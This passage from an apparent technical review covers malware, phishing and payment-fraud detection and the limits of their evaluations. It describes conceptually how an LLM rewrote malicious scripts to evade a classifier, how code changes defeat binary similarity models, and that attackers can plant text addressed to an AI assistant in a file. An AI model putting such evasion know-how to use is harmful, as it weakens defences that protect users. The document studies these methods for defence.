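4. It rejects the verdict if the credibility is below a threshold for that class.

For example, suppose the classifier labels an app harmless, but only 4 of 200 held-back harmless apps are at least as unusual as that app. The label's credibility is 4/200, or 0.02, which is below a threshold of 0.05, so the app goes to an analyst.

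Reviewing the apps a detector sets aside takes an analyst's time, and the benefit depends on which apps those are. In the table above, setting aside 10,283 apps helped DREBIN about as much as labelling 709. For MaMaDroid, setting apps aside lowered the score on the remaining apps, which can happen when the detector sets aside many of its correct detections. F1 equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), so a detector with 40 correct detections, 20 false alarms and 60 missed apps, for example, has an F1 of 0.50. If it sets aside 15 of the correct detections and 5 of the false alarms, its F1 on the rest is 50/125, or 0.40. The score doesn't include the 15 detections, although the analyst may well confirm them.

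Herzog and colleagues compared sixteen combinations of detector and confidence score, each with a target of rejecting 400 apps a month. In nine combinations, rejection lowered F1 on the remaining apps. All four Transcendent combinations improved, by 6 to 7 points, and the best rose from 38.4% to 45.4%. However, the study replaced Transcendent's usual method of choosing thresholds, which needs labelled apps, with one that doesn't. F1 still fell over time about as fast with Transcendent as without it, and Transcendent's ability to distinguish the classifiers' errors from their correct verdicts declined faster.

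The analysts' workload was also hard to control. The target was to send them 11.7% of new apps on average, but the actual share ranged from 8.9% to 23.6%, depending on the confidence score. An operator could therefore need about twice as many analysts as planned.

Rejection works only if the apps a detector misclassifies differ from its training data. CADE, another system in the comparison, measures how far an app is from the typical examples of each class. Among the 1% of apps it scored as most typical, 16.8% of the verdicts were wrong, about twice the usual error rate for the detectors in the study. Malware that resembles the harmless apps in the training data gets a confident verdict, so no analyst reviews it.

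## Malicious scripts rewritten to look like ordinary code

Many web pages contain scripts, small programs that run in the visitor's browser and are usually written in JavaScript. Attackers use scripts to steal passwords or to redirect visitors to a fake sign-in page. In December 2024, Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t*, which describes how an LLM rewrote a few hundred malicious scripts without changing what they did. The company's own classifier had flagged the original scripts but labeled 88% of the rewritten ones harmless.

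### One behaviour, many programs

Programmers can code the same behaviour in many ways. To set a stored number to zero, for example, a program can overwrite it with zero or subtract it from itself. A program with only 20 such choices has 2²⁰ (more than a million) versions that all do the same thing.

Karbab (2026), in *AsmRAG*, makes "the same thing" precise by using traces. A trace is the record of what a program does in one run, such as the files it writes and the network requests it makes. A rewrite preserves the behaviour if

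for every *τ* in Tr(*P*), there is a *τ′* in Tr(*T*(*P*)) such that *τ* ≈ *τ′*

Here *P* is the original program, *T*(*P*) is the rewritten one, and Tr gives the set of traces a program can produce. The symbol ≈ means that two traces have the same effects. Under this definition, the rewritten program may do more than the original but not less, so a malicious program keeps its harmful behaviour.

Static analysis examines the code, so any rewriting changes its evidence. Dynamic analysis runs the program in an isolated environment and records what it does. For a malicious script, this can include the web addresses it requests, the files it writes and the system settings it changes, as in *JsDeObsBench* (2025).

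Dynamic analysis requires more resources but works better on disguised code, as Rullo notes in *Phantomware* (2026). But it records only what happens during the test. If a script waits for a mouse click or for a visitor from a particular country, the test may record no harmful behavior.

### How Unit 42 tested its classifier

The classifier was a deep-learning model that scored scripts by static analysis. The researchers could see its score for each rewritten version and used it to guide further rewriting. Lowd and Meek's spammer had a similar advantage when sending test messages. Criminals can rarely see a commercial product's internal scores, so they would probably succeed against this classifier less than 88% of the time.

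Unit 42 used its own behaviour analysis tool to check that the rewritten scripts still worked. The tool simulates several paths that a script could take and lists the script's actions, such as redirecting the browser or adding content to the page. Unit 42 discarded any version whose actions or network activity differed from the original's. This is a much stronger check than the wording comparison in the scam-call study, although a simulation can miss actions that depend on unusual conditions.

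Checking that rewritten code still works is essential because LLMs often break it. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Obfuscated XSS Payloads for Machine Learning-Based Detection* (2026) tested LLM-rewritten scripts used in cross-site scripting, an attack that makes a trusted website run the attacker's code. Most of the rewritten scripts no longer behaved like the originals in a browser, even after the researchers had trained the LLM for the task.

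In Unit 42's detailed example, rewriting a phishing script lowered the classifier's score from almost 1 to less than 0.01. On VirusTotal, 13 products had flagged the original, but none flagged the rewritten version, even four days later. Unit 42 also reports "significant reductions" in VirusTotal detections for the other scripts, but gives no average.

Unit 42 doesn't name the LLM or give the exact number of scripts. The exact number matters little, because with 300 scripts the margin of error on 88% would be about four percentage points. Unit 42 also omits the classifier's threshold and false positive rate, which matter more because a high threshold reduces false alarms but makes evasion easier.

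In independent work on Windows malware, *LLMalMorph* (2025) used an LLM to make 618 variants of ten malicious programs. Antivirus detection typically fell by 10% to 15% for several of the more complex programs, while up to 91% of attacks succeeded against one machine-learning detector. Because 91% is a maximum, these figures don't show how much more vulnerable machine-learning detectors are on average.

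### What the classifier may have learned instead of behaviour

Attackers and honest developers both obfuscate code, or make it deliberately hard to read. *CASCADE* (2025), which describes a Google tool for undoing obfuscation, explains that websites deliver JavaScript to the browser as source code. A company that wants to protect a valuable algorithm therefore has a good reason to obfuscate it.

Palo Alto Networks' *Engineers at Work* reports that in a set of about 200,000 labelled scripts, over 75% of the malicious ones were obfuscated, compared with under 20% of the harmless ones. It warns that classifiers trained on the text of such scripts could become "simple obfuscation detectors".

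The formula for the four-word filter gives obfuscation a weight of at least ln(0.75/0.20) = +1.32. If the filter also counted the absence of obfuscation, a script without it would get a weight of ln(0.25/0.80) = −1.16 or lower. Replacing obfuscated code with natural-looking code would therefore lower a malicious script's total by about 2.5, even if the script stole the same passwords.

The size of the imbalance depends on how researchers count. ITPro's *A quarter of all malicious JavaScript is obfuscated* gives a much lower share for malicious scripts, a quarter, and reports obfuscation on only 0.5% of the 20,000 top-ranking websites. One figure counts scripts and the other counts websites, but they still suggest that a classifier could easily mistake obfuscation for harm.

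Ready-made obfuscation tools make this shortcut easier to learn because they alter every script in predefined ways. They can also add material, such as code that never runs. Ren, Qiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of Obfuscation* that these additions can make a detector less effective. If the same tool produced many of the malicious training examples, a classifier can recognise the tool's traces without learning what the scripts do.

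Unit 42 compared LLM rewriting with a popular obfuscation tool by measuring the entropy, or randomness, of the text. The usual formula is

*H* = −(the sum, over all characters, of *p* × log₂ *p*)

where *p* is the share of the text that a given character makes up. A text that uses 64 characters equally often has an entropy of 6 bits per character. Ordinary code scores lower because it uses some characters far more than others. The LLM's versions had entropy much closer to that of the original scripts than the tool's versions did, so a classifier that treated high entropy as suspicious would have less evidence against them.

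This explanation is plausible but unproven. In Unit 42's worked example, the original script was already fairly readable, so losing an obfuscation tool's traces can't explain why its score fell. Unit 42 says the original scored highly because it closely resembled malicious scripts in the training data. The classifier may have learned the names and phrases of known phishing scripts as well as the traces of obfuscation tools. Researchers could separate these effects by training classifiers on data in which malicious and benign scripts were obfuscated with the same tools equally often, as Aghakhani and colleagues did with packers.

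Some newer datasets contain other differences between harmless and malicious scripts. One of the two datasets in *Breaking Obfuscation* (2025) combines 150,000 harmless scripts from one collection with 1,357 malicious scripts from another, so a classifier could learn to tell the collections apart rather than recognize malicious code. The study's detector uses an LLM to undo obfuscation before classifying a script. This should remove some misleading features, but it cannot correct for differences between the collections.

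### Retraining on rewritten scripts

Unit 42 then retrained the classifier on rewritten scripts that were still labelled harmful, a method called adversarial retraining. The researchers made 10,000 rewritten versions of real phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier and added them to the training data. They report a 10% increase in the classifier's detection rate on real malicious scripts from 2022 onwards.

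This is a useful test because the scripts appeared after the classifier's training examples. Many of these scripts were probably written without an LLM, so learning to recognise LLM-written code is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Unit 42 suggests that retraining made the classifier less sensitive to superficial changes.

However, it is unclear whether the 10% gain is in percentage points or relative to the old detection rate, which Unit 42 doesn't give. If the old classifier caught 60% of the later scripts, for example, the retrained one would catch 70% in the first case and 66% in the second. Lowering the classifier's threshold could also have raised detection, usually with more false positives, but Unit 42 doesn't report how false positives changed. It also doesn't report how many new rewrites would get past the retrained classifier.

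Unit 42 describes adding only malicious rewrites to the training data. A classifier trained this way could learn to treat LLM-written code as a sign of harm and raise false alarms, just as a phishing detector can learn to flag machine-written prose. Adding harmless scripts rewritten by the same LLM would reduce this risk.

The company trained its current detector on tens of thousands of rewritten scripts. Unit 42 says in one place that this detector catches thousands of malicious web pages a week, and in another that it catches tens of thousands of attacks. Neither figure measures how many of these the old classifier would have missed.

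### What adversarial retraining leaves open

Instead of the plain average error, adversarial training in its standard mathematical form reduces

the average, over all examples *x*, of the largest error on *T*(*x*) for any change *T* in a chosen set

Unit 42's method approximates this by adding altered copies of malicious scripts to the training data. Either way, the detector trains only on the chosen kinds of change, as Lowd and Meek's spam filters did.

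Rullo makes the same objection and adds that many evaluations use the same attack to create both the training and test examples, so they can't show whether the detector would withstand a different attack. In an earlier study that Rullo reviews, adversarial training sometimes helped but didn't consistently protect against varied attacks.

An attacker can also change a program's behaviour, not just its code. In Rullo's example, a family of ransomware (malware that locks files and demands payment) stops encrypting files directly and runs its code inside another program. The victim still loses the files, but the steps are different, so training a detector on rewritten copies of the old version may not prepare it for the new one.

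Another problem is that a new attack may have too few examples to produce many varied copies. Rullo's own system, Phantomware, creates artificial examples by taking the lists of numbers a detector uses to represent harmless programs and shifting them in directions associated with malware. Because it doesn't generate working programs, there is no need to check that each variant runs, but the examples may not correspond to anything an attacker could write.

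*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) tested retraining on an LLM that looks for security flaws in code. Retraining made some kinds of code changes less effective at evading the model, but it may have made the model more vulnerable to others, and it reduced accuracy on ordinary code.

### How a model's design creates blind spots

A model can learn only from the information its designers give it, so their choice of information can cause blind spots, as training data can. *Fool Me If You Can* (Kim et al., 2026) tested six models that judge whether two pieces of compiled code do the same thing. Security companies can use such comparisons to find known malware in a new file, although the models themselves don't judge whether code is malicious.

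The researchers started with 620 files of ordinary software, made by compiling about 155 programs with four settings each. They produced 9,565 variants by applying eight kinds of change that preserve a program's behaviour. The table shows recall before and after two kinds of change. Recall is the share of matching functions (self-contained pieces of a program) that the model recognised as matching.

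| Model | Instructions rewritten or rearranged locally | Blocks of code reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Genius | 94.3% → 56.4% | 95.2% → 90.7% |
| Gemini (not Google's LLM) | 88.6% → 55.4% | 90.5% → 85.7% |
| Asm2Vec | 81.9% → 73.3% | 69.8% → 68.7% |
| SAFE | 78.2% → 50.9% | 76.2% → 69.5% |
| Trex | 90.5% → 83.1% | 89.7% → 86.1% |
| BinShot | 95.3% → 27.1% | 97.2% → 3.6% |

BinShot had the highest recall on unaltered code but failed almost completely when the order of the code's blocks changed. It processes instructions without a map of how the program moves between blocks. Genius and Gemini use such a map, which changes little when only the order of the blocks in the file changes.

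The map was a weakness when the researchers restructured the program's flow. Recall fell from 95.2% to 27.9% for Genius and from 90.5% to 29.4% for Gemini, while BinShot was relatively unaffected. A buyer who saw only one of these tests could therefore choose the wrong model for the attacks they would face.

An attacker might also want a false match, for example to make malicious code resemble code that an engine accepts as harmless. Uhm and colleagues made BinShot match unrelated functions by adding instructions that never run. With up to 20 added instructions, between 61% and 98% of attempts succeeded, depending on the function they imitated. With up to 100, at least 98.9% succeeded.

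Uhm and colleagues suggest that training on altered code could help, but they leave testing this to future work. More varied training data may make BinShot less sensitive to reordering, but the model still can't use a map that it never receives. The study also excludes packing and commercial obfuscation tools, so its results don't cover some of the most common ways to disguise code.

### Comparing functions by what they do

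Karbab's AsmRAG uses code similarity to detect malware. It compares the functions in a new file with a database of functions from known malicious and harmless programs, in four steps:

1. It separates the file into functions and removes those that resemble standard software libraries.
2. An LLM trained partly on code turns each remaining function into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that functions with similar purposes should get similar lists.
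3. It finds the most similar functions in the database and calculates what share of the total similarity comes from malicious ones. It flags the new function if the share exceeds 0.70.
4. It labels the file malicious if it has flagged more than 15% of the remaining functions.

Suppose a function has two malicious neighbours with similarities of 0.95 and 0.85, and a harmless one with a similarity of 0.60. The malicious share is (0.95 + 0.85)/(0.95 + 0.85 + 0.60) = 0.75, so AsmRAG flags the function. An analyst can then inspect the matching malicious code.

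Karbab tested AsmRAG on 40,814 programs, reserving newer files for the test. AsmRAG had an F1 of 96.0%, compared with 93.0% for a classifier using EMBER's features. Over the roughly 18 months of test files, AsmRAG's F1 fell from 96.8% to 95.1%, while the EMBER classifier's fell from 94.8% to 90.5%.

The difference was much larger when Karbab recompiled the source code of five malware families with different settings. The reported F1 for the EMBER classifier fell from 93.2% on the least optimised files to 76.4% on the most heavily optimised. AsmRAG's fell from 96.8% to 94.0%. (The published losses of 18.0% and 2.9% are relative to the starting scores.)

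This is good evidence that AsmRAG can recognise known malware after recompilation, but poor evidence that it can detect new malware, because the database contained other versions of the test programs. Karbab left out the versions compiled with the setting under test but kept those compiled with the other settings. The test sets, as Karbab describes them, also contained only malware, so they don't show whether recompiled harmless programs would cause more false alarms.

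An attacker can also get past AsmRAG's scoring rule by adding harmless functions, which lower the proportion of functions flagged, although Karbab says the rule resists dilution. If AsmRAG flags 4 of 20 functions (20%), it labels the file malicious. After the attacker adds 10 harmless functions, the share falls to 4 of 30 (13%) and the file passes. The library filter would prevent this only if it removed enough of the added functions. Counting flagged functions instead would avoid the problem but could cause more false alarms on large programs.

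Karbab acknowledges that AsmRAG struggles with malware that shares no logic with anything in its database. It also fails when a commercial tool hides a program's original functions by translating the program into instructions for a custom virtual machine. Karbab excluded packed files from the tests. AsmRAG needs powerful graphics processors and is too slow to scan every file on a user's computer, so Karbab proposes running it in the cloud on files that a faster detector has already flagged.

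### A phishing file disguised with business vocabulary

Evidence from outside the code can expose a disguised script. Microsoft's *AI vs AI detecting an AI obfuscated phishing campaign* (2025) describes an attack the company detected on 18 August 2025. The attackers used a small business's hijacked email account to send what looked like a shared PDF, mostly to organisations in the United States. The attachment was an SVG file, an image format that can contain scripts.

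The file contained an invisible business chart and a long list of words such as "revenue" and "shares". A script used the words to reconstruct hidden instructions, which sent the reader to a page with a security check. Microsoft blocked the attack before seeing the next page, but expected it to be a fake sign-in form.

Microsoft lists five signs that gave the attack away:

- The sender's and recipient's addresses were the same, with the real targets hidden in the blind-copy field.
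- The attachment was an SVG file with a name that made it look like a PDF.
- The script led to a domain already linked to phishing.
- The code was obfuscated, even though the method was new.
- The phishing site tracked visitors and collected details about their browsers.

Business vocabulary could hide the code's purpose but did not change the delivery method or the destination. An attacker could avoid some of these signs by using a new domain or addressing each email normally. But that takes work beyond rewriting the script, and a detector that combines several signs can miss one and still block the attack.

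Microsoft infers from the file's style, including wordy comments and unnecessarily elaborate code, that an LLM probably helped write it. The assessment came from Security Copilot, Microsoft's own AI assistant, which can make mistakes, and attackers can put text addressed to such an assistant in a file. Microsoft's product blocked this campaign, but that doesn't show how many similar files it misses.

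## Payment fraud models that learn from their own decisions

Models that score card payments use amounts, times, device and network details, and the customer's earlier payments, as in *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), rather than wording that an attacker could soften. Many of these features are informative only when compared with a customer's usual behaviour. A £900 purchase late at night is routine for one customer and strange for another, so fraud detection systems also calculate features such as a customer's average spending and the location of the last purchase.

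Just as a phisher can reword an email, a thief can make fraudulent payments resemble the customer's usual ones. Such payments usually bring in less money, and the money still has to reach someone the thief controls.

*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) measured how much a customer's payment history affects fraud detection, using 16,140 payments from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. A language model that saw only the current payment caught 21.6 percentage points less of the fraud than a conventional classifier. When it also saw the customer's recent payments, it caught 5.0 points more. It also blocked more payments, but its precision rose, so a looser threshold can't explain the gain.

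Tan and colleagues suggest that the conventional classifier had learned a shortcut, treating customers with long histories as safer. If so, it would also treat a thief who takes over an old account as safer.

### What blocking a payment hides

In most of the earlier cases, someone collected emails or files and then trained a detector on them. A payment engine helps create its own training data by deciding which payments go through. Customers may later dispute a fraudulent payment that the engine allowed, but a payment it blocked has no outcome to observe. This is called the problem of selective labels.

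Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and the engine blocks 60 of these and 40 honest ones. That leaves 9,900 allowed payments, including 40 frauds, and customers report 25 of the 40 in time for the next round of training. The recorded fraud rate among allowed payments is then 25/9,900, or 0.25%, although the true rate among all payments is 1%.

If the operator labeled the blocked payments as fraud, the total would be 125 frauds, or 1.25%, which looks much closer to the true rate. But 40 of those 125 payments came from honest customers, and the 15 unreported frauds would still be labeled genuine.

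Both choices distort what the next model learns. Say that 50 of the 100 frauds and 200 of the 9,900 honest payments come from a device the customer has never used before. The engine relies heavily on this feature, so it blocks 48 of those 50 frauds, and all 40 of the honest payments it blocks have the feature too. One of the 25 reported frauds also has it. The formula for the four-word filter gives these weights:

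| Training data | Frauds with a new device | Genuine payments with a new device | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payments, correctly labelled | 50% | 2.0% | +3.21 |
| Allowed payments only | 4% | 1.6% | +0.90 |
| All payments, with blocked ones labelled fraud | 71% | 1.6% | +3.78 |

A model trained only on allowed payments has little evidence linking new devices to fraud, because the old engine blocked most of those frauds. If the model replaces the old engine, it may allow them until customers report enough for retraining to restore the weight given to new devices. Labelling blocked payments as fraud has the opposite effect, because each honest payment the engine blocks trains the model to block similar ones, unless the customer complains and someone corrects the label.

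### Investigators' labels and late reports

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) described in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* how a deployed fraud detector gets its labels. Fixed rules block the most obvious frauds, and a classifier then scores the remaining payments. Investigators call the holders of the riskiest cards and label their recent payments. Other fraud labels come from customers who dispute a payment, and any payment that nobody disputes within a set period counts as genuine. These labels are less accurate because some customers rarely check their statements, according to *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022).

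The researchers used more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived after seven days. The table compares random forests trained on different labels from 2014 and 2015. AUC again measures how well each model ranks fraudulent payments above genuine ones.

| Labels used for training | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked | AUC |
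|---|---|---|
| Investigators' labels | 32 | 0.87 |
| Delayed labels | 25 | 0.94 |
| Both, in one training set | 25 | 0.91 |
| Both, in separate classifiers whose scores are averaged | 37 | 0.94 |
| Correct labels for every payment in the past week | 30 | 0.96 |

Investigators label only cards that already looked suspicious. A classifier trained on those labels is good at choosing among suspicious cards but poor at ranking everyday payments, which is why its AUC is low. When both kinds of label were combined in a single training set, the delayed labels had far more influence because they greatly outnumbered the investigators' labels. Averaging two classifiers, one trained on each kind, gave both kinds equal influence.

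The classifier in the last row was trained on labels that no bank could have. It ranked payments best overall but found fewer fraudulent cards than the averaged pair, perhaps partly because it learned from seven days of payments while the pair learned from fifteen.

A fixed delay of seven days is optimistic because chargebacks, which reverse a card payment after a dispute, can arrive months later, according to *TRIDENT-Seq*. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues raised the delay to 15 days, the averaged pair still found 38 fraudulent cards per 100, but they also doubled the number of days of investigators' labels.

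They removed the card number from the features to prevent another shortcut. One stolen card often appears in several frauds in old records, so a classifier could score well by memorizing card numbers. In practice, the bank blocks a card after the first fraud it detects, so memorizing its number doesn't help catch later frauds.

### Applications to open a bank account

*Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Bank Account Fraud datasets, which can be used to study change over time and whom the errors affect. The six datasets are synthetic, modelled on real online applications for a bank account. They contain no payments, but account applications have the same labelling problem, because a bank can discover fraud only among the applicants it accepts. The bank that supplied the original data had rejected applicants only on regulatory and basic eligibility grounds,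 so its labels are more complete than most.

Each dataset has a million applications spread over eight months. Fraud makes up between 0.85% and 1.5% of each month's applications and is more common in the later months. Because fraud is so rare, most alarms would be false at the 5% false positive rate used in the tests.

In the main dataset, the most accurate models flagged honest applicants over 50 more than three times as often as younger ones. At an overall false alarm rate of 5%, they would flag roughly 11% of honest older applicants and 3% of honest younger ones. Older people made only 23% of the applications but would receive about half of the false alarms. If a bank labelled rejected applicants as fraudsters, about half of the honest people it mislabelled would therefore be over 50, and training on those labels would push the next model further towards treating older age as a sign of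 fraud.

Fraud was about twice as common among the older applicants, perhaps because criminals impersonate older people to get larger credit limits. But the models were about equally unfair on a version of the data where fraud rates differed more between the age groups, so the difference in rates doesn't fully explain the unfairness.

Another version of the dataset imitates fraudsters who learn to avoid detection by adding two features that help identify fraud for six months and then stop helping. Models trained on the first six months did much worse in the last two months than models trained on a similar dataset where the features kept working. Splitting the data randomly into training and test sets would have hidden this drop, as it did with Android malware.

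### Scams in which the customer pays

In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal persuades the customer to send the money. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, counts these scams separately from unauthorised fraud. Losses from them rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025, while unauthorised losses fell 5% to £703.4 million (Payment Expert, 2026). Tennant's *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report* gives 248,070 recorded cases, so the average loss was about £2,300.

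The payment record in such a case can look normal because the customer uses their own phone, in their usual location, with the correct password. It may show a large payment to a new recipient, but so would a legitimate first payment to a builder. The record doesn't include the story the caller told the customer, which a call transcript might. UK Finance therefore describes these scams as a problem of protecting customers as well as monitoring devices and transactions.

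Investigators usually check an alert by asking the customer whether they made the payment, which can also produce a wrong label. A victim who still believes the scammer will truthfully say yes, and the scam enters the training data as a genuine payment. To uncover the scam, the investigator would have to ask what the payment was for, but scammers often tell victims what to answer.

Victims report some scams less often than others. Suppose fake bank employees scam 100 customers and fake romantic partners scam another 100. Eighty victims of the bank scam report it, but only 20 victims of the romance scam do, because the rest are ashamed or still believe in the relationship. In the training data, 80 bank scams but only 20 romance scams are then labelled as fraud, and the other 80 romance scams are labelled as genuine. A model trained on these labels will tend to give romance scams low fraud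 scores. Investigators will then call fewer of the victims, some of whom might have learned of the scam from that call.

Rules on refunds can also change the labels. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). This gives victims more reason to report fraud, so recorded fraud could rise even if actual fraud does not. A model trained on data from before and after that date could treat the change in reporting as a change in criminal behaviour.

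### Correcting for selection

One repair is to give more weight to the kinds of payment that are underrepresented in the labelled data. The standard formula, importance weighting, is

*w* = P(labelled) / P(labelled | *x*, *y*)

where *x* is the payment's features and *y* is whether it is fraudulent. If a kind of payment is a quarter as likely as the average payment to receive a label, each labelled example counts four times. But if the engine blocks every payment of some kind, there are no examples to count.

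Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this on the investigators' labels, and the number of fraudulent cards found fell from 32 to 26 per 100. Investigators mostly check likely frauds, so the formula reduced the influence of the most useful examples. The weighted version also used a different kind of random forest, which may explain some of the drop. When the researchers instead drew the labelled payments at random from those above €500, weighting helped.

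Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained a fraud model directly on 3.91 million unlabelled payments that eBay had blocked, along with 2.06 million labelled ones that it had allowed. During training, a formula written by a language model scored each of the fraud model's decisions. The score depended on the actual outcome for allowed payments and on the risk assigned by eBay's newest existing models for blocked ones.

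The table shows precision measured in money, meaning the share of the blocked value that was fraudulent, over four later months.

| Share of fraud value caught | eBay's existing score | Trained on allowed payments | Trained on allowed and blocked payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47% | 50% | 55% |
| 85% | 40% | 44% | 46% |
| 90% | 30% | 33% | 36% |

The monthly results are weaker. With 80% of the fraud value caught, the new model beat the existing score by 8 points over the four months together but by no more than 3.5 in any single month, and it was slightly worse in July. One possible reason is that each month had its own threshold in the monthly comparisons. The new model beat the model trained only on allowed payments in 7 of 12 monthly comparisons.

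The fraud labels came from chargebacks, which blocked payments never produce, so the test could not show whether the new model was right about the kinds of payments eBay had blocked. Qu and colleagues warn that their method can pass on the old system's bias. Their instructions to the language model described customers returning after a long absence as "historically over-blocked", but the formula it wrote still rewarded blocking these customers at a lower risk score than established buyers. Returning customers may commit more fraud than established buyers, but nobody can tell how much of the old over-blocking remains without knowing which blocked payments were fraudulent.

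### Letting a random sample through

The most direct way to get the missing labels is to allow a few payments that the engine would have blocked. In the example with 10,000 payments, releasing a random 5% of the blocked ones lets 5 through, 3 of them fraudulent on average. Each released payment represents 20 blocked ones. Collecting 100 labels this way takes 200,000 payments and lets through about 60 frauds. If each fraud costs £500, the labels cost £30,000, and the estimate that 60% of blocked payments are fraudulent still has a margin of error of about 10 points. An operator could release only small payments, but would then get no labels for large ones.

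Released payments do not reveal the frauds that customers fail to report. Finding those frauds requires checking allowed payments. In the example, only 15 of 9,875 such payments are unreported frauds, or about one in every 660 checks. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect investigators to ignore requests for these checks, because each one would leave a more suspicious card unexamined.

Insurers usually investigate the claims with the highest predicted risk. In simulations in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025), a model updated on those claims could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud however many it saw. Choosing claims at random, with a probability proportional to predicted risk, appeared to solve the problem. An insurer would then be 20 times as likely to investigate a claim with a 20% risk as one with a 1% risk, but would still investigate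 some low-risk claims. The method has not been tested on real claims, where the model may also have the wrong form.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, calculated how much of analysts' time random audits would take by simulating them on three public datasets. The system decided between 67% and 84% of cases automatically, yet analysts still had to review between 24% and 46% of all cases. These figures imply that the audits covered about 10%, 20% or 30% of the automatic decisions, depending on the dataset. On the dataset of cryptocurrency transactions, audits took more of the analysts' time than the cases the system left to them.

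### Waiting for the labels to mature

Waiting longer before training gives customers time to report more fraud, but the labels then describe older fraud. Deng proves that past labels cannot guarantee the current error rate unless the operator assumes some limit on how fast it can change. Deng's method makes that assumption explicit and allows automatic decisions only if

upper estimate from past audits + (largest assumed change per week × average age of the labels in weeks) ≤ permitted error rate

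For example, an operator might permit an error rate of 1%, estimate from labelled cases that the rate is at most 0.7%, and assume that it changes by up to 0.1 percentage points a week. If the labels are two weeks old, the rate could have reached 0.9%, so the system may decide. If they are four weeks old, it could have reached 1.1%, so the cases go to analysts. If fraud changes faster than the operator assumed, the error rate is no longer guaranteed to stay within 1%.

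Tan and colleagues show that a short delay in labelling payments can weaken fraud detection. In their test, labels became available after two weekly cycles. A coordinated attack in the eighth week accounted for 206 of that week's 235 frauds, and the conventional classifier missed much of it. Regular retraining raised the share of fraud caught by only 9.2 percentage points, because the latest training data predated the attack. The language model that compared each payment with the customer's recent ones had not seen a labelled example of the attack either, but it caught 38.4 percentage points more than the classifier that was never retrained.

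## Language models used as detectors

The LLMs that reword attacks can also detect them. The operator gives the model an email, script or transcript with an instruction, such as "Decide whether this email is phishing", and the model writes a verdict. It can do this without training on a labelled collection of emails, so it doesn't directly inherit the faults of any one collection.

An LLM writes one token at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible next token. If the instructions ask for TRUE or FALSE, its score for an email is in effect

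score = P(TRUE | instructions, email)

The same email can therefore get a different verdict if the instructions change. The score also depends on the model's parameters, which come from training on general text and often from fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). The instructions, the general text and the fine-tuning examples can each introduce a bias. For example, much public advice on phishing warns of urgency and bad spelling, so a model may learn from general text to associate both with phishing. Most of the studies below use only the written verdict, so the operator has no numerical threshold to adjust.

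### Small models against trained classifiers

*Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (Thapa, Chahal and colleagues, 2025) compared five small LLMs with conventional classifiers. The LLMs were compressed and ran on a single computer. Three were Qwen 2.5 models, and two were versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to write out reasoning before answering. The false positive rates below are estimates based on the published recall and AUC. The last column counts unusable answers as errors.

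| Model (billions of parameters) | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy with unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 49% | 24% | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14) | 55% | 27% | 11% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32) | 81% | 80% | 18% | 71% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen (7) | 72% | 82% | 40% | 63% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen (14) | 79% | 76% | 18% | 75% |

The conventional classifiers were 95% to 98% accurate, and the best neural network reached 98.8%. But they had trained on emails from the collection used in the test, which combines TREC 2007 with Enron-Spam, and the LLMs had not. When Pajola and colleagues tested detectors on unfamiliar emails, the ranking reversed, and most LLMs outperformed every trained classifier.

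The LLMs were also at a disadvantage because the labels mark spam, while the LLMs were told to decide whether each email was "a phishing/scam attempt". Suppose 550 of 1,000 emails are labelled spam, and 300 of those are ordinary advertisements. A detector that made no mistakes about phishing and scams would flag only the other 250, so measured against the spam labels, its recall would be 45% and its accuracy 70%.

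In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) had two larger models sort 23,100 emails into phishing, spam and valid mail. Given the subject and body, Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 434 of the spam emails as phishing and 4,930 as valid. Qwen 2.5 72B labelled 5,419 of the spam emails as valid. A model asked only about phishing would probably let most of these spam emails through, and Thapa and colleagues would have counted each one as a miss.

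The false alarms are harder to attribute to the labels. The two most accurate LLMs flagged about 18% of the emails labelled legitimate, far too many for a mail filter. Relabelling a sample by hand as phishing, other spam or legitimate would make the comparison fairer, as would testing the conventional classifiers on mail from a collection they had not trained on.

A sample answer in the instructions may also have caused errors. It gave "urgent language and a suspicious link" as the reasons for flagging an email. LLMs tend to follow examples, so this one may have encouraged them to rely on urgency, a cue that a polite rewrite removes. Thapa and colleagues did not repeat the test without the sample answer, so its effect is unknown. They also did not test reworded emails, and their figures for rewording come from Afane and colleagues.

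### Instructions as a source of bias

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) compared different instructions for the models. One version only asked for a classification, while another also listed five signs of phishing, including an urgent tone and poor grammar. The test used 180 legitimate emails and 20 phishing emails, and the false positive rates can be calculated from the published precision and recall.

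| Model | Recall, plain | Recall, with list | False positives, plain | False positives, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 87.5% | 4% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80% | 100% | 2% | 5% |
| Grok-3 | 65% | 97.5% | 3% | 21% |

The list made all three models flag more legitimate mail. The exact figures are doubtful, because a single test on 20 phishing emails can't produce a recall of 87.5%, and Grok-3's published F1 does not match its precision and recall.

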